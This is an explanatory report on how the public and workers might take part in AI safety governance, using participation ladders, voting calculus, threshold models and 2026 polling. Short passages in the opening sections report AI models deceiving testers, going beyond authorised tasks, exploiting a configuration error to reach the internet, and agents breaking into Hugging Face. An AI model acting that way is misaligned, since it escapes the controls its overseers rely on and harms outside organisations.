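# Public and worker engagement with AI safety governance decisions

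## What counts as taking part in a decision about AI safety

Decisions about AI safety determine which risks a company, workplace or society will take, and with what precautions. A small number of people make most of these decisions: executives and senior researchers at AI developers (the companies that train advanced models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) and officials and legislators in a few governments. The results also affect everyone else, including most of the developers' own staff. Public and worker engagement refers to attempts to give these other people some part in the decisions. Its vocabulary comes mostly from older fields, chiefly urban planning, labour relations and the study of voting.

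A safety decision is a choice about what AI risk to accept and under what safeguards. These decisions range from whether to train a model to whether to put a camera in a delivery van, and different people make them.

### The decisions and who makes them

Some decisions are made long before a particular model exists, such as where to set a risk threshold, the level of capability at which a developer commits to stronger safeguards. OpenAI publishes its thresholds in its Preparedness Framework. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra had reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. This means that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI wrote the threshold and judged whether its own model met it.

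The same company decides whether to release a model. OpenAI had planned to launch a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026, but shelved it in late September. Internal tests had found more deceptive behaviour than in the earlier model and a tendency to go beyond the authorised task without checking back, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, called such choices a trade-off and said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", which OpenAI had also set.

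Pausing and resuming training works in much the same way. In September 2026, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and the company stopped training its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The public heard of the restart on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). By then, people outside the company were three weeks too late to argue against resuming.

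Developers also decide what a model refuses to do. Anthropic sets out the principles for its Claude models in a document called a constitution, and OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec. Anthropic has tried asking the public about such principles in a research project, Collective Constitutional AI. *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) lists the project among the early experiments of this kind. Anthropic still chooses what goes into the constitution its models train on.

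Elected legislators make laws, and they hold hearings and meet lobbyists before they vote. Colorado passed a pioneering AI law in 2024 and has since repealed and replaced it. Rose takes this as a sign that lawmakers find it hard to keep up. Governments can also act through the courts. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging about 80 incidents of "loss of control".

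In a workplace, the employer decides what to install. In 2021, Amazon began fitting AI cameras in the vans of its American delivery contractors, and drivers who did not consent to them could not keep driving. Companies that do consult their staff tend to consult executives first. At a conference of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, the researcher and union member Matt Buckley called it "bizarre" that companies consult executives and salespeople about AI before the workers who build and maintain it (reported in Computer Weekly's *Inclusive approaches to AI governance needed to engage public*). Some European countries, however, give elected staff bodies a legal say.

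In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire), who may inspect unreleased models, source code and training data and question the researchers. The assessors report their findings but have no vote on how OpenAI responds. They are also specialists chosen by the company, so their presence does little for the people who bear the risk.

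### The people who might take part

Staff of AI developers know the most because they see test results first and know which checks a team skipped to meet a deadline. They can lose their salary, their shares and their career in an industry with few employers. Their scarce skills give them considerable leverage. They can decline a task, leave, speak in public or act together, as the signatories of a staff letter did in July 2026.

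Workers elsewhere know how a system behaves when it is used on the job. Karen Gregory, a sociologist who spoke at the same conference as Buckley, said gig workers "know precisely where they're failing", referring to the systems that direct them. She added that a delivery rider in Edinburgh can name every pothole in the city but has no way to pass such knowledge to a regulator. These workers could lose pay, control over their work, and sometimes their jobs or physical safety. A union can bargain or strike, but this puts pressure on the employer and little on the developer whose model the employer bought.

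Users see ordinary failures such as confident wrong answers, bad medical advice and refusals that make no sense. They can lose money, privacy or health when they rely on a system that makes mistakes. A large corporate customer can ask for contract terms, while a single user can cancel a subscription without any developer noticing.

Citizens include people who have never opened a chatbot. Few know how a model works, but they know their own surroundings and which risks they would accept for which benefits. *AI backlash is brewing* (2026), from the Institute for Human Rights and Business, describes communities near data centres that face higher utility bills and strained water supplies. Accidents can also harm citizens who had no part in them. After a group of OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI reviewed its models' past activity and informed more than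 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents. Citizens can vote, sue, protest or object to a building permit, but all of these are slow.

One person may belong to several of these groups. Larger groups tend to have less leverage. Unlike several hundred million voters, a few thousand engineers could hold up a release next week.

### How much power participants get

"Participation" can mean anything from filling in a questionnaire to holding a veto. The standard tool for distinguishing these practices is *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969), which sorts them into eight rungs by how far citizens can determine the outcome. Sherry Arnstein had been chief adviser on citizen participation in Model Cities, a US federal programme for poor urban neighbourhoods, and had watched officials use "participation" to mean almost anything.

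| Rung | What participants get | Arnstein's illustration |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Manipulation | A place on a rubber-stamp committee | Advisory committees that lent their names to urban renewal plans |
| 2. Therapy | Correction of their attitudes | Tenant groups steered into clean-up campaigns |
| 3. Informing | Facts, with no channel for reply | Pamphlets, posters, news media |
| 4. Consultation | A hearing, with no assurance of any effect | Attitude surveys, neighbourhood meetings, public hearings |
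| 5. Placation | Advice, or a few seats that others can outvote | Hand-picked poor residents on public boards |
| 6. Partnership | A negotiated share in the decision, under rules neither side can change alone | Joint policy boards |
| 7. Delegated power | A majority of seats, or a veto | Resident-led boards in a handful of cities |
| 8. Citizen control | Full charge of policy and management | Neighbourhood corporations with direct funding |

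Arnstein calls the bottom two rungs non-participation, the next three tokenism and the top three citizen power.

Staff surveys at AI developers and public comments on draft rules both belong on rung 4 of Arnstein's ladder, alongside public hearings. Arnstein objected that people answer surveys without knowing their options. Poor mothers kept telling interviewers that they wanted small playgrounds, but she suggests that playgrounds might have ranked lower if the mothers had known that free prepaid health insurance was possible. Employees are in the same position when they rate their comfort with a launch date without being told that a delay is possible.

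A citizens' panel usually reaches rung 5. Its members are drawn by lot and study a question before they recommend anything. They know their options, which is an improvement over a survey, but the sponsor keeps the right to judge whether their advice is feasible. The panel would reach rung 6 only if the sponsor had agreed beforehand to rules it could not later drop.

An elected board seat is harder to place because its rung depends on the other seats and on the powers that come with it. One worker among a dozen directors is on rung 5. Residents of Philadelphia held five of the eleven seats on their Model Cities committee. Arnstein still counts that as partnership, because no plan could go to the city council until the residents' organisation had reviewed it and both sides had settled their differences, and because the organisation had more than $20,000 a month to pay its own planners and organisers.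 In Cambridge, Massachusetts, elected residents held sixteen of twenty-four seats, which is rung 7, although federal law gave the final decision to the city council.

Power-sharing of this kind was rare. Arnstein counts about fifteen of the programme's first 75 cities that shared power to a significant degree, and in all but one of those, residents had forced the city to do so. This is one practitioner's count, made early in the programme, and she wrote to provoke. Still, it suggests that organisations may not offer the upper rungs unasked.

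She acknowledged that the ladder simplifies real life, which might have 150 rungs, and that neither the powerful nor the powerless are a single bloc. The ladder also ranks decisions by how much power participants have, and a decision made higher up may be no wiser. This matters for safety decisions because some are technical, such as how to patch a server, and few people would want a referendum on those.

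### Speaking up, leaving and believing it matters

Whatever level of participation an organisation offers, people have to decide whether to use it. The economist Albert Hirschman gave the classic account of this choice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Unhappy members or customers can leave (exit) or complain and try to change the organisation (voice), and loyalty affects which they choose. Exit is a poor signal because the organisation cannot learn from a departure what was wrong. The later essay *Models of Man and Models of Policy* calls voice "rich in information". When customers use voice instead of leaving, the organisation also cannot take the easy course of shedding its most demanding ones.

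When an AI developer's most worried researchers resign quietly, the developer loses their warnings as well as their work, and the researchers who remain are on average less worried. Exit is also not available to everyone. A user can switch to another product and an engineer can change employers, but a citizen cannot escape a model that attacks computer networks, so voice is the only option citizens have.

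Whether people speak up depends partly on two beliefs that political scientists measure separately. Internal efficacy is a person's belief that they understand a matter well enough to take part in deciding it. External efficacy is the belief that those who decide will respond. The usual scale for internal efficacy asks respondents to agree or disagree with four statements and gives a score from 0 to 16, according to EMERGE, a library of survey measures at the University of California San Diego. The scale dates from the 1988 US election study. Niemi, Craig and Mattei (1991) tested it in *Measuring Internal Political Efficacy in the 1988 National Election Study* and found that the four items measure the same thing, which is distinct from both external efficacy and trust in government.

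Internal and external efficacy need different remedies. A safety engineer may be sure of her judgement but also sure that management will ignore it, and more training would not help her. Someone else may trust the decision-makers to listen but feel he has nothing worth saying. Margaret Colling, who sat on a People's Panel on AI in Britain in 2023, said afterwards that she "would never have expected to have any cohesive opinions" on such a technical subject. Four days of learning had raised her internal efficacy, but only a response from the people in charge could justify external efficacy.

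### Why widen participation, and why not

Advocates of participation most often cite legitimacy. IHRB points out that a few companies, and very few people inside them, control the most advanced systems, while those who bear the consequences have not consented to them and often do not know about them. On this view, even a good decision is defective if the people it binds had no part in it. Advocates also say that participation builds trust, but the evidence for this is thinner. Rose cites a finding by Audrey Tang, formerly Taiwan's digital minister, that new forms of engagement raised citizens' trust from 9% in 2014 to 70% in 2020. But students occupied the parliament at the start of that period, a new party took office during it, and the response to Covid-19 at the end of it was widely admired, so nobody can say how much of the rise came from the engagement.

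The argument from local knowledge is more modest and easier to check. Arnstein describes planners in Denver who assumed that poor residents needed consumer education lessons because neighbourhood shops were overcharging them. The residents explained that the shops also gave credit and cashed their welfare cheques. Although this was only consultation, rung 4 on Arnstein's ladder, the planners dropped the lessons and agreed to set up credit institutions instead.

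Wider participation might also act as a check on commercial pressure, which OpenAI concedes exists. In a November 2026 essay, summarised in The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026), OpenAI said that the September pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage and called for shared standards so that cautious developers do not fall behind. People who gain nothing from a launch can weigh its risks without worrying about that disadvantage. Citizens fit this description better than a developer's staff, many of whom own shares and so profit from the launch.

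The objection to all this is that such decisions require expertise. Judging whether a model can break into a hardened network takes years of training, and a badly informed vote could make things less safe. Rose's answer is a division of labour in which the public sets values and priorities and experts carry them out. This division is hard to maintain because the definition of a threshold like "Critical" settles both the technical question of what Astra can do and the value question of how much danger to tolerate from it, so whoever drafts the definition has already made much of the value judgement.

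In an emergency, there is a strong objection that engagement takes too long. OpenAI's whole pause lasted 11 days, scarcely enough time to invite a panel, let alone hear from it. The objection is much weaker for thresholds and refusal rules, which developers write well before they are needed. At the Turing conference, James Scott, an adviser to the British government on responsible technology, complained that engagement often comes after the key decisions have been made.

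Some secrecy protects everyone. While testing its defences during the pause, OpenAI found a flaw in Brotli, a common data-compression tool, that would let attackers run their own code on other people's machines. Discussing it openly before a fix was released would have helped the attackers. But secrecy also protects the company, and an outsider cannot easily tell which purpose it serves. Even OpenAI's invited assessors work under limits, which thezvi describes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently.

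The last objection is that participation can be captured, because those who turn up are seldom a fair sample of those affected, and organised groups turn up most. Officials who reviewed the Model Cities programme in 1968 found that participants came largely from the upwardly mobile working class, and that their agreement to a plan was a poor guide to the views of the unemployed and the young. Well-funded interests have an even greater advantage. For example, IHRB reports that technology companies successfully lobbied for provisions in EU law that keep the energy and water figures of individual data centres from nearby communities.

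## How a person weighs taking part against staying out

Taking part requires time and can be risky, which helps explain why some groups turn up more than others. Commenting on a draft rule takes an evening, while signing a staff letter may end a career. Political scientists have studied this choice mainly through voting, where participation is easy to count. Their formula can also serve as a checklist for working out why a consultation drew only forty replies or why a reporting channel receives no reports.

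### The calculus of voting

The economist Anthony Downs argued in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957) that a self-interested citizen votes only if the expected gain exceeds the trouble. William Riker and Peter Ordeshook, both political scientists, added a term for the satisfaction of voting itself. The version in Riker and Ordeshook's *A Theory of the Calculus of Voting* (1968) is:

R = pB − C + D

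R is the net reward from taking part, and a person takes part when R is above zero. B is how much better off they would be if their side prevailed, and p is the chance that their own action changes the outcome. C is the cost of acting, which includes time, money and risk. D is whatever they gain from acting regardless of the result, such as the feeling of having done a duty.

All of these are beliefs and may be wrong. External efficacy, the belief that those in charge will respond, affects p. B, the perceived stake, is how much the decision seems to matter to the person or to people they care about. People with low internal efficacy feel out of their depth, so they expect to have less influence and to spend longer preparing.

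Because p and B are multiplied, raising one does little while the other is near zero. A user may think that a bad release could ruin her but that nobody reads the comments. Her B is large but her p is zero, so she has no reason to write, and frightening her further won't give her one. A company can make the opposite mistake by giving staff a binding vote on the wording of a policy that few of them have read, which gives them a reasonable p but a B near zero. C and D are separate terms, so making participation easier or more satisfying helps whatever p is.

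### A worked example

In this invented example, an employee of an AI developer considers signing a letter that asks the company to delay a launch. She values a delay at $50,000 and sees a one-in-a-thousand chance that her signature will decide the matter, so her expected gain, pB, is $50. If she signs alone, she sees a 1% risk that the company will dismiss her, which would lose her $1 million in company shares. Her expected cost is therefore $10,000, two hundred times the expected gain. If she valued the delay twice as much, pB would rise by only $50. For pB alone to cover the cost, she would have to value the delay at $10 million or have a one-in-five chance of deciding the matter.

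Suppose that a thousand colleagues sign with her. The company cannot easily dismiss them all, so her risk might fall to 0.01% and her cost to $100. The expected gain covers half of that cost, so she signs if following her conscience is worth more than $50 to her. Her own signature is perhaps less likely to be decisive on such a long list, but even if p were zero, she would need a D of only just over $100.

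The example assumes that a 1% chance of losing $1 million is no worse than a certain loss of $10,000. Someone with most of her savings in one company's shares would probably pay more than that to avoid the risk, so the protection of signing alongside many others is worth even more to her. D can also be negative, since signing may feel like disloyalty in a close team that believes in its product.

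### Free riders and people who wait for others

If the letter succeeds, it benefits every employee who wanted a delay, including those who did not sign. Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the standard account of why groups with a common interest often fail to pursue it, starts from this point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* defines a free rider as someone who receives a benefit without helping to produce it. A person can reason that if others have contributed too little, one more contribution will not make up the shortfall, and if they have contributed enough, the person can enjoy the result without contributing.

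Olson thought small groups could escape the problem, particularly if one member gained enough from the shared benefit to provide it alone. Large groups need what he called selective incentives, rewards only for those who contribute or penalties for those who do not. Safety is a hard case because a safer model protects people whether or not they spoke up. An organiser can still reserve other benefits for participants, such as legal advice, payment for their time or the company of people who share their worry.

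Not everyone who holds back is a free rider. A free rider becomes less willing to act as more people join, since others are already doing the work, but the employee in the worked example becomes more willing, because each new signature makes hers safer. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) models people like her by giving each person a threshold, the number or share of others who must act before that person will. At the threshold, perceived benefits overtake perceived costs, or, in the terms of the calculus, R turns positive. Teachers without tenure are easier to dismiss, so Granovetter expects them to have higher thresholds for striking than tenured teachers.

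Granovetter's main example is a hundred people in a square where a riot might start. One person has a threshold of 0 and will riot alone. The others have thresholds of 1, 2, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1. Those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and so on until all hundred are rioting. Then he replaces the person with threshold 1 with someone with threshold 2. The window still breaks, but nobody will join a single rioter, so the riot ends with one participant. Although the two crowds differ by only one person's threshold, a newspaper would report a radical mob in the first case and a lone troublemaker in the second.

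The general rule is r(t + 1) = F[r(t)], where r(t) is the share of the group that has joined by step t and F(x) is the share whose threshold is x or lower. If 60% have joined, the next step includes everyone with a threshold of 60% or less. The process stops when F(r) = r. So a staff letter with three signatures is poor evidence that the rest of the staff are content.

The hundred-person example is fragile because it assumes that people follow their thresholds exactly. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) reran the model with people who sometimes join too early or hold back too long, with an average error rate of about 3%. It drew groups of 100 with an average threshold of 25. When people followed their thresholds exactly, a quarter of the groups mobilised almost completely and the rest stalled. With the small errors, the groups mobilised fully within about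 25 rounds, because someone always joined early when the group would otherwise have stalled. Groups of 1,000 needed only ten rounds, while groups of ten stayed nearly as unpredictable as before.

Macy and Evtushenko conclude that an organiser with a small group must make sure the likely instigators are present, while in a large group it matters more to raise general interest and wait. Both papers' results come from simulations, and the later one lets simulated people who joined by mistake drop out. An employee cannot easily withdraw once her name has appeared on a letter. If the company then dismisses the first signatory, everyone else's threshold for signing goes up.

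People also misjudge each other's views. In pluralistic ignorance, most members of a group privately share a view while each believes that the others do not. Macy and Evtushenko list it, next to free riding, among the standard explanations for why groups with a strong interest in acting are unpredictable, and scholars have used it to explain why the collapse of the Soviet Union came as a surprise. Michael Chwe's 1999 version of the threshold model, described in lecture slides from the University of Illinois, shows how this can block action. In his model, people know only the thresholds of those who talk to them. Two engineers who would each sign if the other did will both stay silent if they have never discussed it. An anonymous survey with published results could break that deadlock without anyone having to go first, but it would not address free riding.

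### Ability, willingness and invitation

The calculus describes a person who is already considering whether to act, and many people never get that far. *Beyond SES* (Brady, Verba and Schlozman, 1995) gives three reasons why people stay out of politics: they can't, they don't want to, or nobody asked them. "Can't" means they lack time, money or civic skills, such as writing a letter to an official or speaking at a meeting. These shortages raise C. "Don't want to" covers a low p, a small B and a weak D. The formula has no term for being asked, because a person nobody has asked may never consider whether to act.

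Three political scientists surveyed more than 15,000 Americans, then interviewed 2,517 of them, and reported the results in *Voice and Equality* (1995) and a summary in The American Prospect. People with family incomes of $15,000 or less were about three-fifths as likely to vote as people with more than $75,000, half as likely to contact an official and one-tenth as likely to donate to a campaign. Free time was unrelated to income and depended on whether people had a job, a working spouse or small children. The poorest campaign volunteers gave four hours a week more than the richest ones, while the richest donors gave nearly 14 times as much money as the poorest. Organisers who ask for time will therefore hear from a broader group than those who ask for money, if they accommodate parents.

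A large stake did not always lead people to take part. The survey asked people who received a government benefit whether they belonged to an organisation concerned with it. Membership was 35% among recipients of veterans' benefits and 24% among recipients of Social Security, the state pension, but 2% among welfare recipients and zero among people on food stamps, who depended on their benefit at least as heavily. Veterans and pensioners had large associations that recruited them, but they were also better off on average, so recruitment cannot explain the whole difference.

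People learn civic skills in organisations, including ones with no political purpose. Running a school book fair, for example, can teach someone how to chair a meeting. American blue-collar workers were more likely to practise such skills in church than in a union, because so few of them belonged to unions. But organisations may not make participation more equal. In 1967 people with the highest incomes were three times as likely as those with the lowest to be active in an organisation, and the ratio was the same in 1990. A company or ministry that sends its invitations through existing associations will mostly reach people who already take part.

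### Fear and futility at work

In a workplace, the person who hears a complaint often also decides the complainant's pay. In *Sounds of Silence*, a short version of an article they published in 2000, Morrison and Milliken use the term "organisational silence" for workplaces where most staff know of a problem but do not tell their superiors. They compare the chief executive of such a workplace to the emperor in "The Emperor's New Clothes". They trace the silence to a shared belief that speaking up is "dangerous and/or futile". In the calculus, the danger belongs under C and the futility under p.

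In interviews with working MBA students, 85% said they had at some point felt unable to raise a concern at work. The figure is high partly because one occasion in a career was enough to count. The paper that reports these interviews also cites a survey of 845 line managers, in which only 29% of first-level supervisors thought their organisation encouraged people to express opinions openly.

Morrison and Milliken trace employee silence to managers. Managers feel threatened by criticism, especially from below, and many assume, without saying so, that staff are selfish, that management knows best and that agreement is a sign of health. Such managers seldom ask for views, and when they do, they ask people who are likely to agree. They put objections to a plan down to self-interest or a failure to understand. Staff notice this and withdraw, which then seems to confirm that they do not care. Morrison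 and Milliken expect the pattern to be worse in tall hierarchies and under top teams that have been together for a long time. They offer this as a theory of how silence develops and do not measure each step.

Staff can overestimate both the danger and the futility of speaking up. If a colleague criticises a plan and soon afterwards misses a promotion, people who hear about it without knowing the reason may conclude that the company punishes critics. A few ignored suggestions can also persuade everyone that management ignores all of them. If staff then stay silent, management may take their silence for agreement. Promises do little to correct such beliefs, so Morrison and Milliken insist that managers back their promises with action.

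Fear of speaking up and the belief that it is futile need separate remedies. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) point out in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* that silence makes sense to an employee who expects a manager to react badly and then make their work harder. According to a Harvard Business Review summary reprinted by NYU Stern (2015), most of the 40 employees in this research had unraised concerns, and the third most frequent reason was the belief that raising them would make no difference. An anonymous channel lowers C but does not raise p. It may even reduce p, because managers cannot ask an anonymous author for details and may discount what they read. Publishing what the company changed after earlier reports raises p but does not protect employees who speak up.

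Some later research questions how much people calculate before speaking up. The study *A Multi‐Level Approach to Direct and Indirect Relationships between Organizational Voice Climate* observes that the usual remedies assume people deliberately weigh the risk and likely effect of speaking. It adds "implicit voice theories", rules people take for granted, such as never correcting the boss in front of others. Someone who follows such a rule out of habit may stay silent even after the company has made it safe and worthwhile to speak.

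### Where the calculus fails

Without D, the formula is very bad at predicting who votes. Suppose that one ballot has a one in ten million chance of deciding a national election and that voting takes $10 worth of time. Voting would be worthwhile only for someone who would gain $100 million from the right result. Almost nobody stands to gain that much, so the formula predicts that almost nobody will vote. Yet turnout in American presidential elections was 63% in 1960 and still 49% at its low point in 1996, according to Verba and colleagues.

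A large enough D closes the gap, but if we simply assume that every voter has a D big enough to explain the vote, the formula fits any behaviour and so predicts nothing. In a 2006 look back at *A Theory of the Calculus of Voting*, Ordeshook acknowledged the worry that D had turned rationality into a tautology. He added that he and Riker had originally wanted to show that people respond logically to how competitive an election is, rather than to explain why people vote at all, and he admitted that their data on this response were weak. D is useful only if researchers measure it separately, as Riker and Ordeshook did with survey questions about civic duty.

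The formula does better at explaining why participation rises or falls. Brookings (2016) makes this kind of argument about US House elections, where 98% of incumbents who ran in 2004 won. When the result is so predictable, citizens have little incentive to follow the campaign, learn about the candidates or vote. On this account, low engagement is due more to how the institution is designed than to the character of the public.

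Aaron Edlin, Andrew Gelman and Noah Kaplan offered a different rescue in *Voting as a Rational Choice* (2007), which does not rely on D. Many voters care about other people, so B should include the benefit to everyone else. Let N be the size of the population, b the average benefit to each person, and α the weight that the voter gives to a stranger's welfare compared with their own. Then

B = B(self) + αNb

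In a reasonably close election, p is roughly K/n, where n is the number of voters and K is a constant. The part of pB that comes from benefits to other people is therefore about Kαb(N/n). A larger country has more voters, which lowers p, but it also has more people who benefit, and the two effects cancel. As an invented example, suppose the better candidate would bring $100 to each of 300 million people and the voter values a stranger's dollar at ten cents. The social part of B is then $3 billion, and a one in ten million chance of securing it is worth $300, far more than a trip to the polling station costs. Turnout also stabilises itself in their model, because p rises when other people stay at home.

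In *Go Vote!*, a post on the academic blog Crooked Timber on the day of the 2008 presidential election, Brian (2008) agreed that a rational voter needs some altruism. But he thought the model relied on heroic assumptions and could not explain why people should vote in safe states, where p is far below K/n.

His objection matters a great deal for safety decisions. Concern for others can greatly change the calculation. If the employee in the worked example believed that a delay would spare a million people $100 of harm each, and counted their losses at a tenth of her own, she would add $10 million to B and $10,000 to pB. That would be just enough for her to sign alone, but it assumes that p is one in a thousand. A company that invites comments has no rule tying its decision to their number, as an election does, so it may receive ten thousand and follow none of them. If p is zero, no amount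 of altruism makes a comment worth writing, and only the people in charge can raise p.

### When staying out is reasonable

Nobody can follow every decision that affects them, and most people leave most decisions to others. Downs argued that a person with little influence has little reason to make the effort to become informed. Another argument for staying out is that some people's absence does no harm. In *Would the Dream of Political Equality Turn out to Be a Nightmare?*, Verba considers the possibility that equal participation would be of lower quality because it would bring in people who are less informed and less supportive of democracy. He weighs this against the false picture of citizens' needs that officials get when participation is unequal.

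His own survey suggests how large that distortion can be. Poor respondents who took a position on policy never asked for less government attention to basic needs, while better-off activists had mixed views. But the better-off were so much more active that they sent officials more messages in favour of cutting social programmes than the poor sent in favour of expanding them. The people who stayed out had in effect left the matter to others who wanted something different.

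Delegation is easier to defend when a person knows who is deciding for them, has reason to think the delegate shares their interests, and would hear of a failure in time to act. An engineer has a good case for leaving launch decisions to her company's safety team if the team can delay a launch and she can read its findings. Her case is much weaker if executives can overrule the team and keep its reports to themselves. Citizens who rely on a regulator are in a similar position. Secrecy about AI systems, even when there is a good reason for it, makes delegation harder to justify because people cannot check on those they trust.

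An engineer who trusts the safety team looks the same as one who has given up, because neither replies to the survey about the launch. Interviews and anonymous questionnaires can reveal the difference. The table lists signs to look for, though one person's silence may have several causes.

| Cause | Sign that reveals it | Remedy that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Futility (low p) | People recall earlier advice that changed nothing | Publish what each round of input changed, or give participants a share in the decision |
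| Low perceived stake (small B) | People cannot name a way in which the decision affects them | Explain the effects on their own work or neighbourhood |
| Fear (high C) | Staff tell friends and outside interviewers about problems but not their managers | Confidential channels, protection against dismissal, joint action |
| Lack of time or skill (high C) | People begin and give up, or parents and less educated people are missing | Pay, childcare, plain briefings, practice |
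| Free riding | People support the aim but lose interest as others join | Smaller groups, or benefits only for those who take part |
| Waiting for others | Many say they would join if a few colleagues did | Recruit the first participants in private |
| Pluralistic ignorance | Most people report a concern and believe that few others share it | Publish the results of an anonymous survey |
| No invitation | People have never considered taking part, but agree when someone asks | Ask individuals directly, beyond the usual contacts |
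| Habit | People say "it's not my place" even where they see no risk | Managers ask for objections regularly and thank those who raise them |
| Reasonable delegation | People can name who decides for them and what would make them step in | Keep the delegate accountable, and do not press people to take part |

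## Finding out why users and citizens stay out

An interview can show why one person ignored a consultation, but researchers have to rely on polls to learn why millions of users and citizens take no part in decisions about AI. Most polls on AI ask only how people feel about it. The answers are mostly negative, but people can worry about AI for years without doing anything about it, so these answers don't show whether the public is ready to act.

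### What to ask

A survey that tries to explain low participation has to distinguish between concern, salience, efficacy and action. Concern is how worried people say they are when an interviewer raises the subject. Salience is how high AI ranks among all the things they think about and act on. Efficacy is either internal (they feel competent to take part) or external (they expect a response). Action is what they have done.

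Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a telephone poll of 1,397 American adults held from 19 to 23 March 2026, already has good wording for a question about concern. Interviewers asked "How concerned are you about AI" and offered four answers from "very concerned" to "not concerned at all". The table includes suggested wording for the rest.

| Quantity | Question | Wording |
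|---|---|---|
| Concern | How concerned are you about AI? | Quinnipiac University |
| Salience | What are the most important problems facing the country today? (open answer) | Suggested |
| Internal efficacy | Do you understand AI well enough to have a useful opinion on how to regulate it? | Suggested |
| External efficacy | If many people like you objected to the release of an AI model, how likely is it that the company would change its plans? | Suggested |
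| Action | In the past 12 months, have you contacted an official, commented on a proposal, attended a meeting or joined a group because of AI? | Suggested |

The salience question has to come first, before any mention of AI brings the topic to mind. Organisers should check what people say they have done against attendance lists or comment records where they can, since people tend to overstate how active they are. A developer can adapt the questions for its users, perhaps starting with "What, if anything, would you change about this product?" and counting how many bring up safety.

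### High concern and smaller personal stakes

Quinnipiac found that 38% of Americans were very concerned about AI and another 42% were somewhat concerned. It also found that 74% thought the government was not doing enough to regulate it. Half of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned, compared with 31% of those who knew hardly anything, so unfamiliarity alone does not explain the concern.

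The exact figures depend heavily on the question. In the Quinnipiac poll, 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), which presents research done with Bentley University, reports that only 39% see more harm than good. But Gallup asked about society in general and let people answer that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, which 52% chose. Both shares had risen in a year, from 44% in Quinnipiac's poll and 31% in Gallup's.

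More people expect AI to hurt others than expect it to hurt them. Seventy percent of Quinnipiac's respondents thought AI would reduce the number of jobs, but only 30% of employed respondents were concerned that it would make their own job obsolete. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop et al., 2026) reports a similar gap in a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults, held from 17 to 23 February 2026. In that survey, 40% expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, and 31% expected a negative effect on themselves. So B in the participation formula may be small for many worried people, unless they care a good deal about strangers.

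### Whether people think they can influence anything

In the same survey, 67% had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. That share fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans but rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats. A Republican president had replaced a Democratic one in the meantime, so the answers probably reflect feelings about whoever is in office as well as views on AI. A somewhat smaller share, 59%, lacked confidence that companies would develop and use AI responsibly. Pew Research Center's *AI in Americans' lives* reports that a majority feel they have little or no control over whether AI is used in their lives.

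Neither question measures external efficacy directly, so these results may not show that people think taking part is futile. Someone may think the government is too incompetent to regulate AI but still believe that it listens to voters. A worker who can't stop an employer from using AI may still expect a vote to change the law.

Internal efficacy is easier to study, but it is a poor guide to knowledge. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* surveyed 5,154 adults online between 5 July and 1 August 2026, using quotas rather than a random sample. Of these, 59% said they understood the basics of how AI works. When asked to judge whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, respondents got 48% right on average, about what they would get by guessing. Daily users were much more confident, with 82% saying they understood the basics, but they got only 49%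 right. Organisers who recruit heavy users will therefore get participants who are more confident but not better informed.

### Very little evidence on action

The published summaries of the Quinnipiac, Pew, Gallup and Rutgers polls do not report how many people have contacted a representative, commented on a rule or joined a group over AI, though other pollsters may have asked. Without such a figure, nobody can work out what share of the 80% who are concerned have acted, or how they differ from those who have not.

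Petitions only partly fill the gap. People who sign Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, a petition led by YouTube creators, endorse the statement that "AI is moving faster than our ability to control it" and call for a global slowdown through international agreements. They enter their name, email address, country and postcode, which the campaign uses to send the signature to their representative. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, has promised to deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels in autumn 2026.

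The campaign advertises creators with more than 300 million combined subscribers. Diario TI's *Team Human reúne a creadores de YouTube para pedir límites* (2026) points out that this number counts subscriptions, not people or signatures, and that one viewer may subscribe to ten of the channels. Even a large number of signatures would show only that many people will do something that takes a minute and carries almost no risk.

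### Whether 2026 made AI more salient

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) draws on a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents rated the use of AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment.

The following summer brought far more alarming news, including the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face. Rutgers found that the share of Americans who felt angry about AI had risen from 19% in late 2024 to 30%. But its interviews began before the break-in and ended after it, and the comparison spans almost two years, so the incident may have had nothing to do with the rise. Anger about AI is also weak evidence of where people rank it among other problems. Opposition to a local data centre was 65% both in Quinnipiac's March poll and in an August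 survey of 1,000 adults described in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026).

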